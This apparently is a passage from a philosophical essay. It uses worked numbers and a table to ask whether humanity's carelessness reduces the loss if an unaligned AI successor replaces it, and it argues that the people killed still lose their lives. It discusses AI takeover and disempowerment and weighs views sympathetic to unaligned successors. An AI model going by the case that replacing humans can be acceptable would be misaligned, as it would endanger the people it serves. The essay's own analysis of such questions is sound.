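Carelessness halves the loss if humanity has no successor, but doubles the net loss from 20 to 40 if an AI replaces it. The net loss grows because the human future that disappears is worth 50 less, while the future that replaces it is worth 70 less.

The same thing happens if we are unsure whether humanity was careless. At even odds, we would expect a human future to be worth 75 and a successor's future to be worth 45, for a net loss of 30. After an accident that makes the odds nine to one that humanity was careless, we would expect them to be worth 55 and 17, for a net loss of 38.

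More generally, carelessness reduces the net loss only if it lowers the value of the human future by more than it lowers the value of the successor's. Changing just one of the four numbers can easily reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Net loss if careful | Net loss if careless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 |
| Careless successor is worth 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Careless successor is worth 80 | 20 | −30 (a gain) |
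| Careless successor is worth −40 | 20 | 90 |
| Careless human future is worth 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Careful successor is worth 50 | 50 | 40 |

The result reverses if a carelessly built successor is worth more than 30, if a careless human future is worth less than 30, or if a carefully built successor is worth less than 60. None of these assumptions is absurd. Someone who thinks that training on human writing gives every AI much the same values might put both successors at 80, which would imply that replacing a careless humanity improves the long-run future. Someone who expects careless humans to spread factory farming across the galaxy might value their future below zero. Someone who doubts that any AI can be conscious could put both successors at zero, and the loss would again be 100 for a careful species and 50 for a careless one.

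An AI's future can also be well short of ideal and still be better than ours, because ours is itself likely to be far from the best. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this argument in an essay on deliberately handing over control. But a carelessly built AI would have to produce a better future than ours without anyone having tried to make that future good.

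The table may also undervalue the careless human future. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?*, a contributor quotes Christiano's conclusion that people should strongly prefer an aligned AI even if they know how to build an unaligned one that is probably a good successor. His reason is that an aligned AI lets humans decide later whether to build a successor, after they have learned how to do it well, an option they would lose if an accident killed them.

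The figure of 50 is too low if it ignores the chance that the careless species would have learned from its mistakes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it would have learned and had a future worth 100, and that its future would otherwise have been worth 50. The expected value of its future is then 75, and the net loss from a careless successor rises from 40 to 65.

### What the people alive would lose

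All of these figures describe the long-run future. They say almost nothing about how much the people who die in the accident have lost.

If a 45-year-old nurse would otherwise live to 85, and her careless species has a 20% risk of extinction per century, there is about an 8.5% chance that some other disaster would kill everyone during those 40 years. That reduces her expected remaining life from 40 years to a little over 38. If the risk never fell, it would reduce her species' expected future from 999 centuries to four. So even if an estimate of the risk makes humanity's future almost worthless, her own future can keep nearly all its value.

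If the accident showed that life was about to become terrible for everyone, for instance because a worse catastrophe was due the following year, the nurse would lose less by dying. But that wouldn't give anyone permission to kill her. A man with three weeks to live can object to being poisoned as firmly as a healthy man can, and no court would acquit the poisoner because the victim was already dying.

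She could also object that the evidence is about other people. She may never have done anything careless, and a low estimate of what governments and AI companies would have done with the next thousand years does not apply to her. This defense would be especially strange coming from the company, which would be offering its own negligence as proof that its victims had less to lose.

Even Barnett, who is unusually sympathetic to unaligned AIs, says that human extinction caused by AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive at the time would die. He adds that this would not be far worse than what will happen anyway, since billions of people will die of old age over the coming decades unless medicine improves greatly. That comparison may be relevant to whether people should delay a technology that could extend their lives. But the nurse would still lose forty years of life, and the AI's future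 would not give them back, however good it was.
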